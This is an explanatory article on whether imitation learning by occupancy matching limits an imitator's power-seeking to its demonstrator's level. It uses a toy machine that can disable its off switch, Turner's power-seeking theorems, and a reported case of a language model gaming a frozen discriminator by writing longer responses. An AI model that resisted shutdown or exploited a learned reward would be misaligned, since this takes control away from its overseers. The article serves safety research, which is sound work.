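# Whether exact occupancy matching limits an imitator's power-seeking to its demonstrator's level

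## Occupancy measures, adversarial imitation and power-seeking

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the imitator, learns a task from recordings of a demonstrator doing it, without a hand-written score for success. The demonstrator, which many papers call the "expert", may be a person or another program. One large group of methods uses occupancy matching, which trains the imitator to reach the same situations, and take the same actions in them, as often as the demonstrator does.

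These methods bear on an old worry in AI safety, that a capable system will seek power whatever its goal. Staying switched on and gathering resources help with nearly any goal, so a system that plans well has a reason to do both. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proved that in a range of simple environments, the best behaviour for most goals avoids deactivation.

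Imitation looks like a way to avoid the problem, because a system that does exactly what a person did, as often as the person did it, should seek power only as much as that person did. Does an exact occupancy match limit the imitator's power-seeking to the demonstrator's level, and how well does that limit hold when the match is only close?

### States, policies and occupancy measures

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state can be the text so far and the action the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) sets up token-by-token imitation this way.

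A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize the expected sum of these numbers. Usually, each step's weight in the sum is γ times the previous step's, where γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.9, the first three steps have weights 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and all the weights add up to 1/(1−γ) = 10.

A small invented shutdown problem illustrates how these ideas relate. A machine starts in a state called ON, with its operators about to switch it off. It can accept, which leads to the state OFF, or disable the switch, which leads to the state POWER. Both OFF and POWER are absorbing, meaning that the machine never leaves them. It has one action in OFF, doing nothing, and four in POWER, all of which leave it where it is. The demonstrator disables the switch with probability 0.1 and then uses the four actions equally often. The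 discount factor is 0.9. The calculations made with this example come from no published work.

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later steps discounted:

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

The sum runs over all steps t from 0 onwards, and P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the policy is in state s at step t. In the shutdown problem, the machine is in ON only at step 0, so ON has a total weight of 1, which the demonstrator splits 0.9 to 0.1. From step 1 onwards, the machine is in either OFF or the POWER state. These steps have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and nine tenths of that goes to OFF.

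| State | Action | Occupancy | Share of discounted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ON | accept shutdown | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| ON | disable the switch | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| OFF | do nothing | 8.1 | 0.81 |
| POWER | four actions together | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Total | | 10 | 1 |

The last column is the occupancy multiplied by (1−γ), which turns it into a probability distribution. Some papers include that factor in the definition, such as *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of imitation methods, while others leave it out. The choice doesn't affect matching, provided the same definition is used for the imitator and the demonstrator.

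In such a table, each state's total occupancy must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the total occupancy of the state-action pairs that lead into it. OFF meets this condition, since 0.9 × (0.9 + 8.1) = 8.1. Burnwal and colleagues call these conditions the Bellman flow constraints. An occupancy measure that satisfies them determines the policy that produced it, at least in the states that policy visits.

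A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's occupancy times its reward. For example, a reward of 1 per step in the POWER state and 0 elsewhere would give the demonstrator an expected reward of 0.9. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected reward under every reward function that depends only on states and actions, including ones nobody thought of during training.

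Here, an exact match means that the imitator's occupancy measure equals the demonstrator's true one. This is a stronger condition than matching the training data. Suppose the data contain twenty runs of the shutdown problem. The demonstrator accepts shutdown in all twenty with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and an imitator that copied such a data set perfectly would never touch the switch. That imitator would be more docile than its demonstrator, but a different unlucky sample can make it less docile.

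A standard measure of how far an inexact match is from exact is total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the shutdown problem, if the imitator differs from the demonstrator only in how often it disables the switch, the distance between their normalized occupancy measures equals the difference between the two probabilities. For example, an imitator that disables the switch with probability 0.2 is at distance 0.1 from the demonstrator.

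### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to imitate, treats each recorded state-action pair as a labelled example and fits the policy by supervised learning, with no practice runs in the environment. It needs few resources, but a small mistake can carry the imitator into a state missing from the recordings, where its next action may be worse, and the errors compound.

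Occupancy matching is meant to avoid this drift by letting the imitator act and comparing where it ends up with where the demonstrator does. The best-known method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, adapted it from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. GAIL uses behaviour in place of images. Its training loop works as follows.

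1. Run the current imitator in the environment and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Train a classifier, the discriminator D, on a mixture of these pairs and the demonstrator's. Its output D(s,a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the demonstrator.
3. Turn that output into a learned reward, −log(1 − D(s,a)), which is high for pairs that look like the demonstrator's.
4. Improve the policy a little by reinforcement learning on the learned reward.
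5. Go back to the first step with the new policy.

(Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as high for the imitator's pairs, and speak of a cost to minimize where others speak of a reward. The algorithm is the same.)

For each state-action pair, a perfect discriminator outputs D, the demonstrator's occupancy divided by the sum of the demonstrator's and the imitator's. Suppose the imitator disables the switch half the time at the start of a round of the loop, so that its occupancies are 0.5 for accepting, 0.5 for disabling, 4.5 for OFF and 4.5 for the POWER state. D is then 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64, for accepting, and the same for OFF. For disabling and for the POWER state, it is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The learned reward per step is therefore 1.03 on the accepting path and 0.18 on the disabling path. Over a whole run, the total reward is 10.3 for accepting and 1.8 for disabling, so the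 policy step lowers the probability of disabling.

Each policy update has to be small. A policy that maximized this reward would accept every time, overshooting the demonstrator's 0.9, and the next discriminator would have to correct it. Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimization, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. They also alternate single updates of the discriminator and the policy, without waiting for the discriminator to become perfect.

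The loop settles when the imitator disables with probability 0.1, because the two sets of pairs are then indistinguishable and D is 1/2 everywhere. The reward is then log 2, about 0.69, at every step, and totals 6.9 over a run whatever the machine chooses. This constant reward carries no information about what the demonstrator was after, so *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) warns against reading GAIL as a method for recovering the demonstrator's reward function.

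In mathematical terms, with a perfect discriminator, the policy in GAIL minimizes

JS(imitator, demonstrator) − λH(π)

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a quantity that reaches its minimum of zero only when they are equal. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is larger the less predictable its actions are, and λ sets the size of this entropy bonus. With λ = 0 an exact match is the best possible solution, provided that the policy class contains one. Ho and Ermon did set λ to 0 in all their reported experiments except on one task, a simulated reaching arm, where a value of 0.001 improved the results slightly.

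Other methods keep the loop and change the measure of difference. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, treats the choice of measure as the central one once imitation is framed as matching two distributions. Each measure has its own formula for the learned reward, and *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) compares several. AIRL uses log D − log(1 − D), which is positive where the demonstrator goes more often than the imitator and negative where it goes less often. A variant of GAIL uses log D, which is always negative, while GAIL's own reward is always positive. At a perfect match, the three rewards are 0, −0.69 and 0.69 per step, respectively. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which policy is best when all runs have the same length, but it can when run lengths vary, as they do in some environments.

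Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure walk. Their demonstrators were policies they had trained by reinforcement learning on each task's true score. On the harder physics tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's score. On the humanoid, it matched the demonstrator's score with every amount of data they tested, while behavioural cloning never got past 60% of that score. These are good results, but two policies can earn the same score in quite different ways, so equal scores do not establish equal occupancy measures. Chirra and colleagues look more directly at the match, judging each reward formula by how far the trained imitator's runs lie from the demonstrator's. They also describe adversarial training as often unstable, which is a reason to regard the exact match as an ideal that real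 training approaches unevenly.

The same loop can be used for language models as well as robots. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* describes a token-level version that would sample completions from the current model, split these and the human-written ones into pairs of preceding text and next token, train a discriminator on the pairs, and use its output as a reward for every token. The paper itself uses a coarser method, giving one reward for each complete response based on selected features of the text.

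### Two meanings of power-seeking

In this literature, power-seeking means behaviour that gains or keeps the ability to achieve many different goals. Avoiding shutdown is the standard example, because a machine that is off can achieve almost nothing. There are two ways to quantify power-seeking, and they measure different things.

One way to measure an agent's power-seeking is by the share of discounted time it spends in states that keep many goals achievable. In the shutdown problem, this is the normalized occupancy of the POWER state, which is 0.09 for the demonstrator. ON also keeps options open, but every policy spends exactly one step there, so time in ON doesn't distinguish between policies. An agent that disables the switch with probability p scores 0.9p. This measure is a property of the policy and can be read directly from the occupancy table.

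The other comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, who attach a number to states. They start from a philosophical account on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and let reward functions stand in for goals. Their POWER of a state s is

POWER(s) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random from a chosen distribution, V(s) is the largest total discounted reward any policy could collect under R starting from s, and E is the average over draws of R. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it begins in. The factor in front puts the result on a per-step scale. If the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an inescapable state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two places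 to stay has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average.

Applying this measure to the shutdown problem takes some care, because Turner and colleagues put rewards on states. The example has a state that is also named POWER, and its four actions all produce the same future. They therefore add nothing to the state's score, which is 1/2, the same as OFF's. The example needs a variant of the measure in which rewards can differ by action. The natural variant averages the best achievable reward per step without subtracting the first reward, because that reward now depends on a choice. OFF has a single action and still scores 1/2. The POWER state scores 4/5, the average of the best of four draws, so disabling the switch now also counts as power-seeking in the formal sense.

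The two measures can easily differ. Turner's POWER describes what a perfect planner could do from a state, regardless of which agent is in it. The demonstrator picks at random among the four actions in the POWER state and makes no use of the choice between them, but the state's POWER is still 4/5.

A state's POWER also depends on the distribution of goals. If the only goal is to be off, then OFF has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore take any distribution of rewards and consider every way of reassigning the rewards among the states. They say a claim holds for "most" distributions if at least as many of these rearrangements support it as contradict it. They proved that when an agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, optimal policies tend, in this sense, to avoid ending up in any one inescapable state, including shutdown. This is because an agent that stays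 on has more places to end up.

### Retargetable decision-makers

That theorem concerns optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as its reward function, can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

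They introduce the idea with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose a ghost kills the player at once, or he survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest utility in two of them, and in the other four the player does best by staying alive. Whenever death has the highest utility, swapping its utility with the cherry's or the apple's gives an assignment that favours survival.

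The general result uses the same count. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and take a procedure whose parameters can be rearranged as the utilities were. Suppose that each parameter setting that favours A has n rearrangements that favour B, and that all these rearrangements are distinct, even across different settings. Then, among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. In Pac-Man, n is 2.

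Turner and Tadepalli show that their result holds for several ways of choosing among options, such as maximizing expected utility, minimizing it, choosing better options with higher probability, and choosing at random among options above a threshold. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that takes the same action whatever its parameters, because such a procedure cannot be retargeted. In their usage, retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the resulting policy. In the theorem, "most" refers to the number of parameter settings, not to how likely a designer is to pick them.

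One of their illustrations has almost the same structure as the shutdown problem. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves. If a procedure greedily picks the move with the highest reward, and the rewards can be rearranged freely, then at least four times as many arrangements lead it to pick one of the other four moves as lead it to climb down the ladder. In the shutdown problem, a reward-maximizing planner in the machine's place could do five things for the rest of time, one in OFF and four in the POWER state. If those five things have different rewards, and accepting shutdown has the same reward as disabling the switch, then the highest of the five rewards falls on OFF in one arrangement out of five. In the other four, the planner always disables the switch. The demonstrator disables it in one run out of ten. The planner's fraction counts arrangements of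 rewards, while the demonstrator's counts runs of a fixed policy. Neither fraction settles whether an imitator trained on a discriminator's output behaves like the planner or like the demonstrator.

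## The case that an exact match passes on the demonstrator's level and no more

An occupancy measure determines a single policy in the states it covers. An imitator that exactly matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure therefore has the demonstrator's policy in those states and disables switches exactly as often, whether or not its training process resembles a planner.

### Recovering the policy from the occupancy measure

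The occupancy table for the shutdown problem came from a known policy, but the calculation also works in reverse. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, proved that any table of non-negative numbers that satisfies the Bellman flow constraints is the occupancy measure of the policy

π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s,a′)

The denominator sums over all the actions a′ available in state s, so it equals the state's total occupancy. Dividing by it cancels the discounted visits to s and leaves the probability of taking action a there. In ON, the demonstrator's occupancies are 0.9 for accepting and 0.1 for disabling, so 0.1/(0.9 + 0.1) recovers the original 0.1 probability of disabling. In the POWER state, each of the four actions has an occupancy of 0.225 out of 0.9, so each has a probability of 1/4.

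Syed and colleagues used the result to write imitation as a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, whose unknowns are the occupancies. In their experiments, an off-the-shelf solver was up to a hundred times faster than earlier methods. Ho and Ermon rely on the same result to treat a policy and its occupancy measure as interchangeable.

The formula fails in a state with no occupancy, where it divides zero by zero. If the demonstrator accepted shutdown every time, for example, the table would contain only zeros for the POWER state. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) fills such gaps by choosing among the actions at random, though any rule would leave the table unchanged. The result therefore covers only the states that the policy visits.

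*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that if two policies have the same occupancy measure, they have the same visited region and choose each action with the same probability in every state of that region. The proof has two steps, both by contradiction.

1. Suppose that one policy visits a state and the other never does. The policy that visits it must take some action there with positive probability, so that state-action pair has a positive occupancy. Under the other policy, the same pair has an occupancy of zero. The two occupancy measures then differ, which contradicts the starting point.
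2. Suppose that both policies visit a state but take some action there with different probabilities. Visits times probability must come to the same number for both, so the policy with the lower probability must visit the state more often. But then it must also have a lower probability for every other action that either policy takes there. Its probabilities would add up to less than the other policy's, although both sets must add up to 1.

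As an example of the second step, suppose that an imitator in the shutdown problem had the same occupancy table as the demonstrator but disabled the switch with probability 0.2. It would have to visit ON with a total weight of 0.5 to reach an occupancy of 0.1 for disabling. It would then have to accept with probability 1.8 to reach an occupancy of 0.9 for accepting, which is impossible.

The match has to cover actions as well as states. Bergerault and colleagues give an example of a game with two players, three states and a shared reward. The demonstrators always choose the same action as each other and earn an average of 2/3 per step. A pair of imitators visits the three states exactly as often as the demonstrators do, but the two always choose different actions from each other and earn −1 per step. In the shutdown problem, matching states alone would determine how often the machine disables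 the switch, because disabling it is the only way into the POWER state, but would not determine what the machine does once it is there.

### From equal policies to equal power-seeking

A run is a sequence of states and actions. Its probability is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probabilities of each action and each move to the next state. The environment determines the probabilities of the starting state and the moves, and it is the same for the imitator and the demonstrator. Their policies choose actions with the same probabilities throughout the visited region, and a run that leaves that region has probability zero under both. Every finite run, however long, is therefore equally likely with the imitator and the demonstrator.

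Any measure of power-seeking calculated from runs therefore has the same value for the demonstrator and an exact imitator. This includes the share of runs in which the machine disables the switch, the share of discounted time in the POWER state, and the average score of the states visited on Turner's measure. It also includes measures that no per-step reward expresses, such as the probability of disabling the switch and then taking the same action three times in a row, which is 0.1 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 0.00625, for both.

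This derivation does not depend on the training method. An imitator that perfectly copies the demonstrator's action probabilities in every state the demonstrator visits will also visit those states as often as the demonstrator does, so perfect behavioural cloning and a perfect adversarial match give the same behaviour. The result is also consistent with Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which counts outcomes across many settings of a training process's parameters. A process can be retargetable in their sense and still produce, for this demonstrator, a policy that disables the switch one time in ten.

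The equality does depend on four assumptions:

- The demonstrator is stationary, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state. A demonstrator who draws one of several policies at the start of a run and keeps to it has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, as Syed and colleagues proved, but its individual runs can look different.
- The recorded state includes everything the demonstrator reacts to. Suppose the demonstrator disables the switch only when the operators look careless, which happens a tenth of the time, and the recordings leave out how the operators look. An imitator that matches the recorded pairs will disable the switch equally often but on unrelated occasions.
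- The imitator acts in the same environment, from the same start. If its operators restart it and try to switch it off ten times, and it resists with probability 0.1 each time, it will resist at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.
- The match is to the demonstrator's true occupancy measure, not just to the recordings.

### When the demonstrator is a bad example

Because the result is an equality, it offers no protection when the demonstrator seeks power. If the demonstrator disables the switch 40% of the time, its occupancies in ON are 0.6 and 0.4, and the formula returns 0.4. An exact imitator will disable the switch in 40% of its runs and spend 36% of its discounted time in the POWER state. If the demonstrator was trained by reinforcement learning, as in Ho and Ermon's experiments, an exact imitator will reproduce any power-seeking that the demonstrator's reward function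 encouraged.

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, list the same property as a weakness of GAIL, although their concern is skill. Flawed demonstrations produce a flawed imitator, and most available demonstrations have flaws. Their example is learning basketball from videos of professional games, in which players lose the ball about 14 times per game.

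Demonstrations often come from many people, in which case the imitator matches the group's average level of power-seeking. Suppose that nine people out of ten always accept shutdown and the tenth always disables the switch. The pooled recordings have the same occupancies in ON as the original demonstrator's. The imitator therefore disables the switch in a tenth of its runs, which makes it more power-seeking than nine of the ten people it learned from.

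As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose changing the target. People score some of the recorded pairs by how likely each is to come from a good policy, and training gives more weight to pairs with high scores. In the shutdown problem, a reviewer could give a score of 1 to accepting and to OFF, and 0 to disabling and to everything in the POWER state. After rescaling, accepting has a tenth of the discounted time and OFF has nine tenths, which is the occupancy measure of a machine that always accepts. But the scores have to be consistent. If a reviewer removed only the act of disabling, the target would still include time in the POWER state but no way to get there, and no policy could match it exactly.

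### Reward learning that ends in an exact match

Ho and Ermon prove that a procedure built on rewards can, at least in theory, produce an exact match, even though a reward maximizer would normally go to extremes. The procedure first uses inverse reinforcement learning to look for a cost function under which the demonstrator does better than every other policy. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy with the lowest expected cost minus entropy. If the search can choose any cost function, without favoring simple or small ones, the resulting policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure.

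The proof starts from the problem of finding the highest-entropy occupancy measure among those that equal the demonstrator's at every state-action pair. Only the demonstrator's own measure meets that constraint. The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to replace each constraint with a penalty for violating it. Here the penalties make up the cost function, which inverse reinforcement learning sets, and reinforcement learning solves the resulting problem. Because any mixture of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure and entropy is strictly concave, the penalized problem has a single best solution. With the right penalties, that solution must be the demonstrator's occupancy measure.

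In the shutdown problem, a suitable cost for each action is the negative logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of taking it. The cost is 0.11 for accepting, 2.30 for disabling, 0 for doing nothing in OFF, and 1.39 for each action in the POWER state. The table below compares four policies, which all choose evenly among the four actions if they reach the POWER state. Costs and entropies are discounted totals over a run.

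| Probability of disabling the switch | Expected cost | Entropy | Cost minus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.44 | 6.93 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 14.78 | 12.48 | 2.30 |

The demonstrator's own policy has the lowest value in the last column, and every other policy is above zero. On cost alone, the best policy would be to accept every time, but the entropy term brings the solution back to 0.1.

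This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always adds power-seeking of its own, because here the planner's best policy is the demonstrator's. But Ho and Ermon do not recommend the procedure for practical use. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never occur in the recordings, and an imitator that matched the recordings exactly could never try those pairs. Exact matching would also require one constraint for every pair, which is far too many to handle. GAIL replaces these constraints with a penalty on the overall difference between the two occupancy measures, so the corollary does not apply to it directly.

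### Limits on rare events without an exact match

Part of the argument still holds when the match is not exact. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator for environments that never restart. That setting is relevant to power-seeking because people may not get a second try once a machine has disabled its own off switch. The imitator keeps a list of policies the demonstrator might be following, weighted by how well each explains the demonstrator's choices so far.

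1. It selects the few candidate policies with the highest weights.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these candidates assigns.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability.
4. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two candidates remain in the shutdown problem, one that disables the switch with probability 0.1 and one that disables it with probability 0.3. The imitator then disables the switch on its own with probability 0.1, accepts shutdown with probability 0.7, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.2. If 0.1 is the true figure, the demonstrator's answers bring the total probability of disabling to 0.12.

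Cohen and colleagues proved that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge has an upper limit, and that the imitator's requests for help become rare over time. The demonstrator need not be stationary, but its true policy must be among the imitator's candidate policies. In a toy test with about half a million candidates, the imitator chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the choices clearly stopped suiting them. Over twenty trials of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per trial, and no client left.

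For a rare and dangerous event, an upper limit on its probability is nearly as good as an equality. But the proof does not apply to GAIL, because GAIL cannot query the demonstrator when it is uncertain.

### Cohen and Hutter on imitating humans

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, *AI Magazine*, 2025) makes a broader and less formal argument about systems that imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would be a terrible imitation of a person on both counts, and easy to distinguish from one. A highly advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it probably won't do this.

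They conclude that anyone who expects the opposite needs a very careful argument, and they reject six attempts at one. Most of these involve some part of the imitator that pursues its own ends. In another, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that the imitator might mistake human actions for optimal planning. They reply that the two are easy to tell apart.

Cohen and Hutter write about supervised learning, the approach behind behavioural cloning, and do not discuss GAIL. Their reasoning has a natural counterpart in GAIL, though, because a good discriminator would give state-action pairs that occur only in a takeover a near-zero probability of coming from the demonstrator. GAIL's learned reward for those pairs would then be close to zero, the lowest value it can take.

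Unlike the uniqueness theorem, which is a proof about exact imitators, their conclusion is a judgement about what very good imitators are likely to do. Their conclusion is also narrower in that it covers only total control and extinction. People resist dismissal and gather money and influence, and a good imitator of people presumably would too.

The weakest step in the argument is from "easy to tell apart" to "unlikely to happen". An imitator that took over the world would be easy to tell from a human, but it could do this rarely and still match its demonstrators closely on average. If it did so in one run out of a million and otherwise copied them perfectly, the total variation distance between its runs and theirs would be at most one millionth, which would normally count as an excellent result.

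The historical premise is also less informative than it appears, because no human has had the means to control all of humanity, so there is no record of what people do with that opportunity. An imitator with abilities beyond any human's could also reach states that no demonstrator visited. The premise about extinction is better supported, because it depends more on what people want than on what they have been able to do.

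Cohen and Hutter do not extend their confidence in supervised imitators to reinforcement learners. A reinforcement learner picks actions because they lead to reward, even if it could work out that its designers want something else. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue that penalizing such a learner for straying from an imitator's policy does not reliably control it. GAIL uses reinforcement learning to train an imitator, so confidence in supervised imitators does not automatically extend to it when the match is close but not exact.

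## The case that matching through a learned reward brings in a planner's incentives

GAIL trains its imitator by reinforcement learning, and each policy update in Ho and Ermon's algorithm credits an action with all the discounted learned reward that follows it. An action that looks nothing like the demonstrator's can therefore become more likely if it leads to states that the discriminator scores well. Disabling the switch takes one step, which has a weight of 1 in the total reward, while the subsequent time in the POWER state has a combined weight of 9.

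The case against relying on the match starts from the fact that real discriminators make errors. If an error makes the POWER state look slightly more like the demonstrator's behaviour than it is, reinforcement learning will favour the route there, and the longer the learner's planning horizon, the more a small error adds to that route's expected return. Behavioural cloning can also overestimate the probability of disabling the switch, but supervised training does not select for errors that increase reward.

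"Planner" is a loose word for such a learner, since GAIL has no model of the environment and discovers good actions by random exploration. Turner and Tadepalli also caution that reward changes a network during training but does not necessarily become the network's goal. But the objection depends only on training selecting policies that behave as a planner would.

### The learned costs at an exact match

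Ho and Ermon's Proposition 3.2 describes where reward learning ends up if everything works. Their exact-match result let inverse reinforcement learning choose any cost function freely. The proposition adds a charge ψ(c) for choosing the cost function c, which can make some cost functions expensive or rule them out. Inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning then produces the policy that minimizes

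ψ*(ρ_imitator − ρ_demonstrator) − H(π)

where H(π) is the policy's entropy and ψ*(x) is the largest value that Σ x(s,a)c(s,a) − ψ(c) can take for any cost function c. In other words, ψ* is the most by which the imitator's expected cost could exceed the demonstrator's, after subtracting the charge. With no charge, a cost function can magnify any difference without limit, so only an exact match keeps the penalty finite. GAIL's charge turns ψ* into the Jensen-Shannon divergence, apart from a constant.

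The proof can be read as a game between two players.

1. One player chooses the imitator's occupancy measure and wants a low score. The other chooses the cost function and wants a high score. The score is the imitator's expected cost minus the demonstrator's, minus the imitator's entropy and the charge.
2. The score is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost function, so the result is the same whichever player moves first.
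3. The players' best choices therefore form a saddle point, where neither can do better by changing alone. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the cost function at this point.
4. As in the exact-match proof, only one occupancy measure gives the lowest score for that cost function, so reinforcement learning has to arrive at the occupancy measure of the saddle point.

Without regularization, the learned costs are the penalties from the exact-match proof, known in optimization theory as the dual variables of the matching constraints. Ho and Ermon interpret some older inverse reinforcement learning methods as repeatedly adjusting these penalties and solving a full reinforcement learning problem after each adjustment.

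At this saddle point, the imitator is optimal for the learned costs when its entropy is included in the objective, and it also matches the demonstrator exactly. A planner that optimizes those costs and a copy of the demonstrator can therefore behave differently only if training has not reached the saddle point, or if the environment changes while the costs stay the same.

GAIL without an entropy bonus reaches the same match less stably. Its learned reward is constant at the match, so every policy in the shutdown problem is optimal, and the reward alone does not keep the imitator's probability of disabling the switch at 0.1. The next discriminator pushes the probability back when it drifts. If it rises to 0.2, a perfect discriminator gives a total reward of 7.5 for accepting shutdown and 4.1 for disabling the switch, which pushes the probability down. If it falls to 0.05, the totals are 6.7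 for accepting and 11.0 for disabling, which pushes it up.

In the second case, the learned reward is higher for disabling the switch, although the discriminator has made no error. The higher reward is a correction, and it works only if the discriminator keeps updating. If the designers froze the discriminator at that point and trained the policy to maximize its output, the machine would end up disabling the switch every time.

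### Frozen rewards and changed environments

In an experiment in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, a language model exploited a frozen reward. The reward was the score from a discriminator, which received eight features of each response, including its length, and scored longer responses higher. The researchers froze the discriminator and trained a model, already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, to maximize that score. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532.

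They measured the match by how often the discriminator scored a random demonstration above a random response from the model. A rate of 0.5 means the discriminator does no better than chance. With the frozen discriminator, the rate fell to 0.076, so the model's response nearly always scored higher than the demonstration. When they kept refitting the discriminator to the model's recent responses, response length stayed near 648 tokens and the rate near 0.54. A separate judge model preferred the refitted version's responses to the original model's in 85.8% of decided comparisons, against 58.1% for the frozen version.

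This is good evidence that reinforcement learning exploits flaws in a learned reward, and that retraining the discriminator can stop this. But this flaw was easy to correct because length was one of the discriminator's inputs, and retraining cannot correct a difference that the discriminator cannot detect.

A reward that produces an exact match in one environment can also fail in another. The table gives two cost functions for the shutdown problem. Costs A come from the exact-match calculation, and the 1.39 cancels the entropy from the four actions.

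| Action | Costs A | Costs B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | 0.11 | 9.11 |
| Disable the switch | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Do nothing in OFF | 0 | −1 |
| Each action in POWER | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Costs B add 9 to the cost of accepting shutdown but subtract 1 for every step the machine spends in OFF. When shutdown is permanent, the discounted reductions total 9, so the overall cost of accepting is the same under both sets. A learner that minimizes cost minus entropy disables the switch with probability 0.1 under either set. No amount of demonstration data from this environment can determine which set is better.

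Suppose the operators now switch the machine back on after one step in OFF and then try to shut it down again. A learner retrained in this environment with Costs A still disables the switch with probability 0.1 at each attempt. With Costs B, it disables the switch more than 99.9% of the time, because accepting shutdown still has a cost of 9.11 but is now rewarded only once before the machine faces the same choice again. An imitator that kept its old policy would stay at 0.1, so the extra power-seeking comes from planning again with a reward learned under different conditions.

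### Power-seeking theorems applied to an imitator

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem counts settings of a decision procedure's parameters, and for an exact imitator the relevant parameter is the demonstrator. Imagine five demonstrators in the shutdown problem. One always accepts shutdown, and each of the other four always disables the switch and then repeats a different one of the four actions. Relabelling the options turns any of these demonstrators into any other, so exact imitation is retargetable. Four of the five imitators disable the switch, as the theorem leads one to expect.

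Yet each imitator does exactly what its own demonstrator does. The four-to-one ratio describes a tendency across demonstrators, so it doesn't show that an imitator will exceed the one it copied. If the designers choose a demonstrator who disables the switch one time in ten, the theorem gives no reason to expect the imitator to disable it more often.

This reasoning fails when the match is inexact, because the policy then also depends on things like the network's starting weights and the discriminator's errors. Suppose GAIL has reached the match, so every option has the same learned reward. Then add a different small error to the reward of each of the five things the machine could do permanently, and leave accepting and disabling equally rewarded. A learner that fully maximizes this reward picks the option with the largest error. In four out of five arrangements of the errors, that option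 is in the POWER state.

Here the four-to-one ratio does describe an excess, since the demonstrator hasn't changed. In actual training, small policy updates and new discriminators would restrain the learner before it fully optimized the reward. Freezing the reward removes the discriminator's correction. If the designers also reuse the reward in a new environment, the theorem applies to the resulting planner as to any other.

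Researchers dispute how much we can learn about real agents from such counts. Thorstad (2026) criticizes the earlier theorems of Turner, Smith and colleagues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, and expects many of his remarks to apply to the results that extend them.

Thorstad's first objection is that the theorems don't show that AI threatens humanity's survival. That would require showing that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, but the theorems show only that many goals favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Money helps a person achieve many goals, he points out, but it doesn't follow that the person would rob a bank. This objection matters less here, because the question is whether an imitator avoids shutdown more often than its demonstrator.

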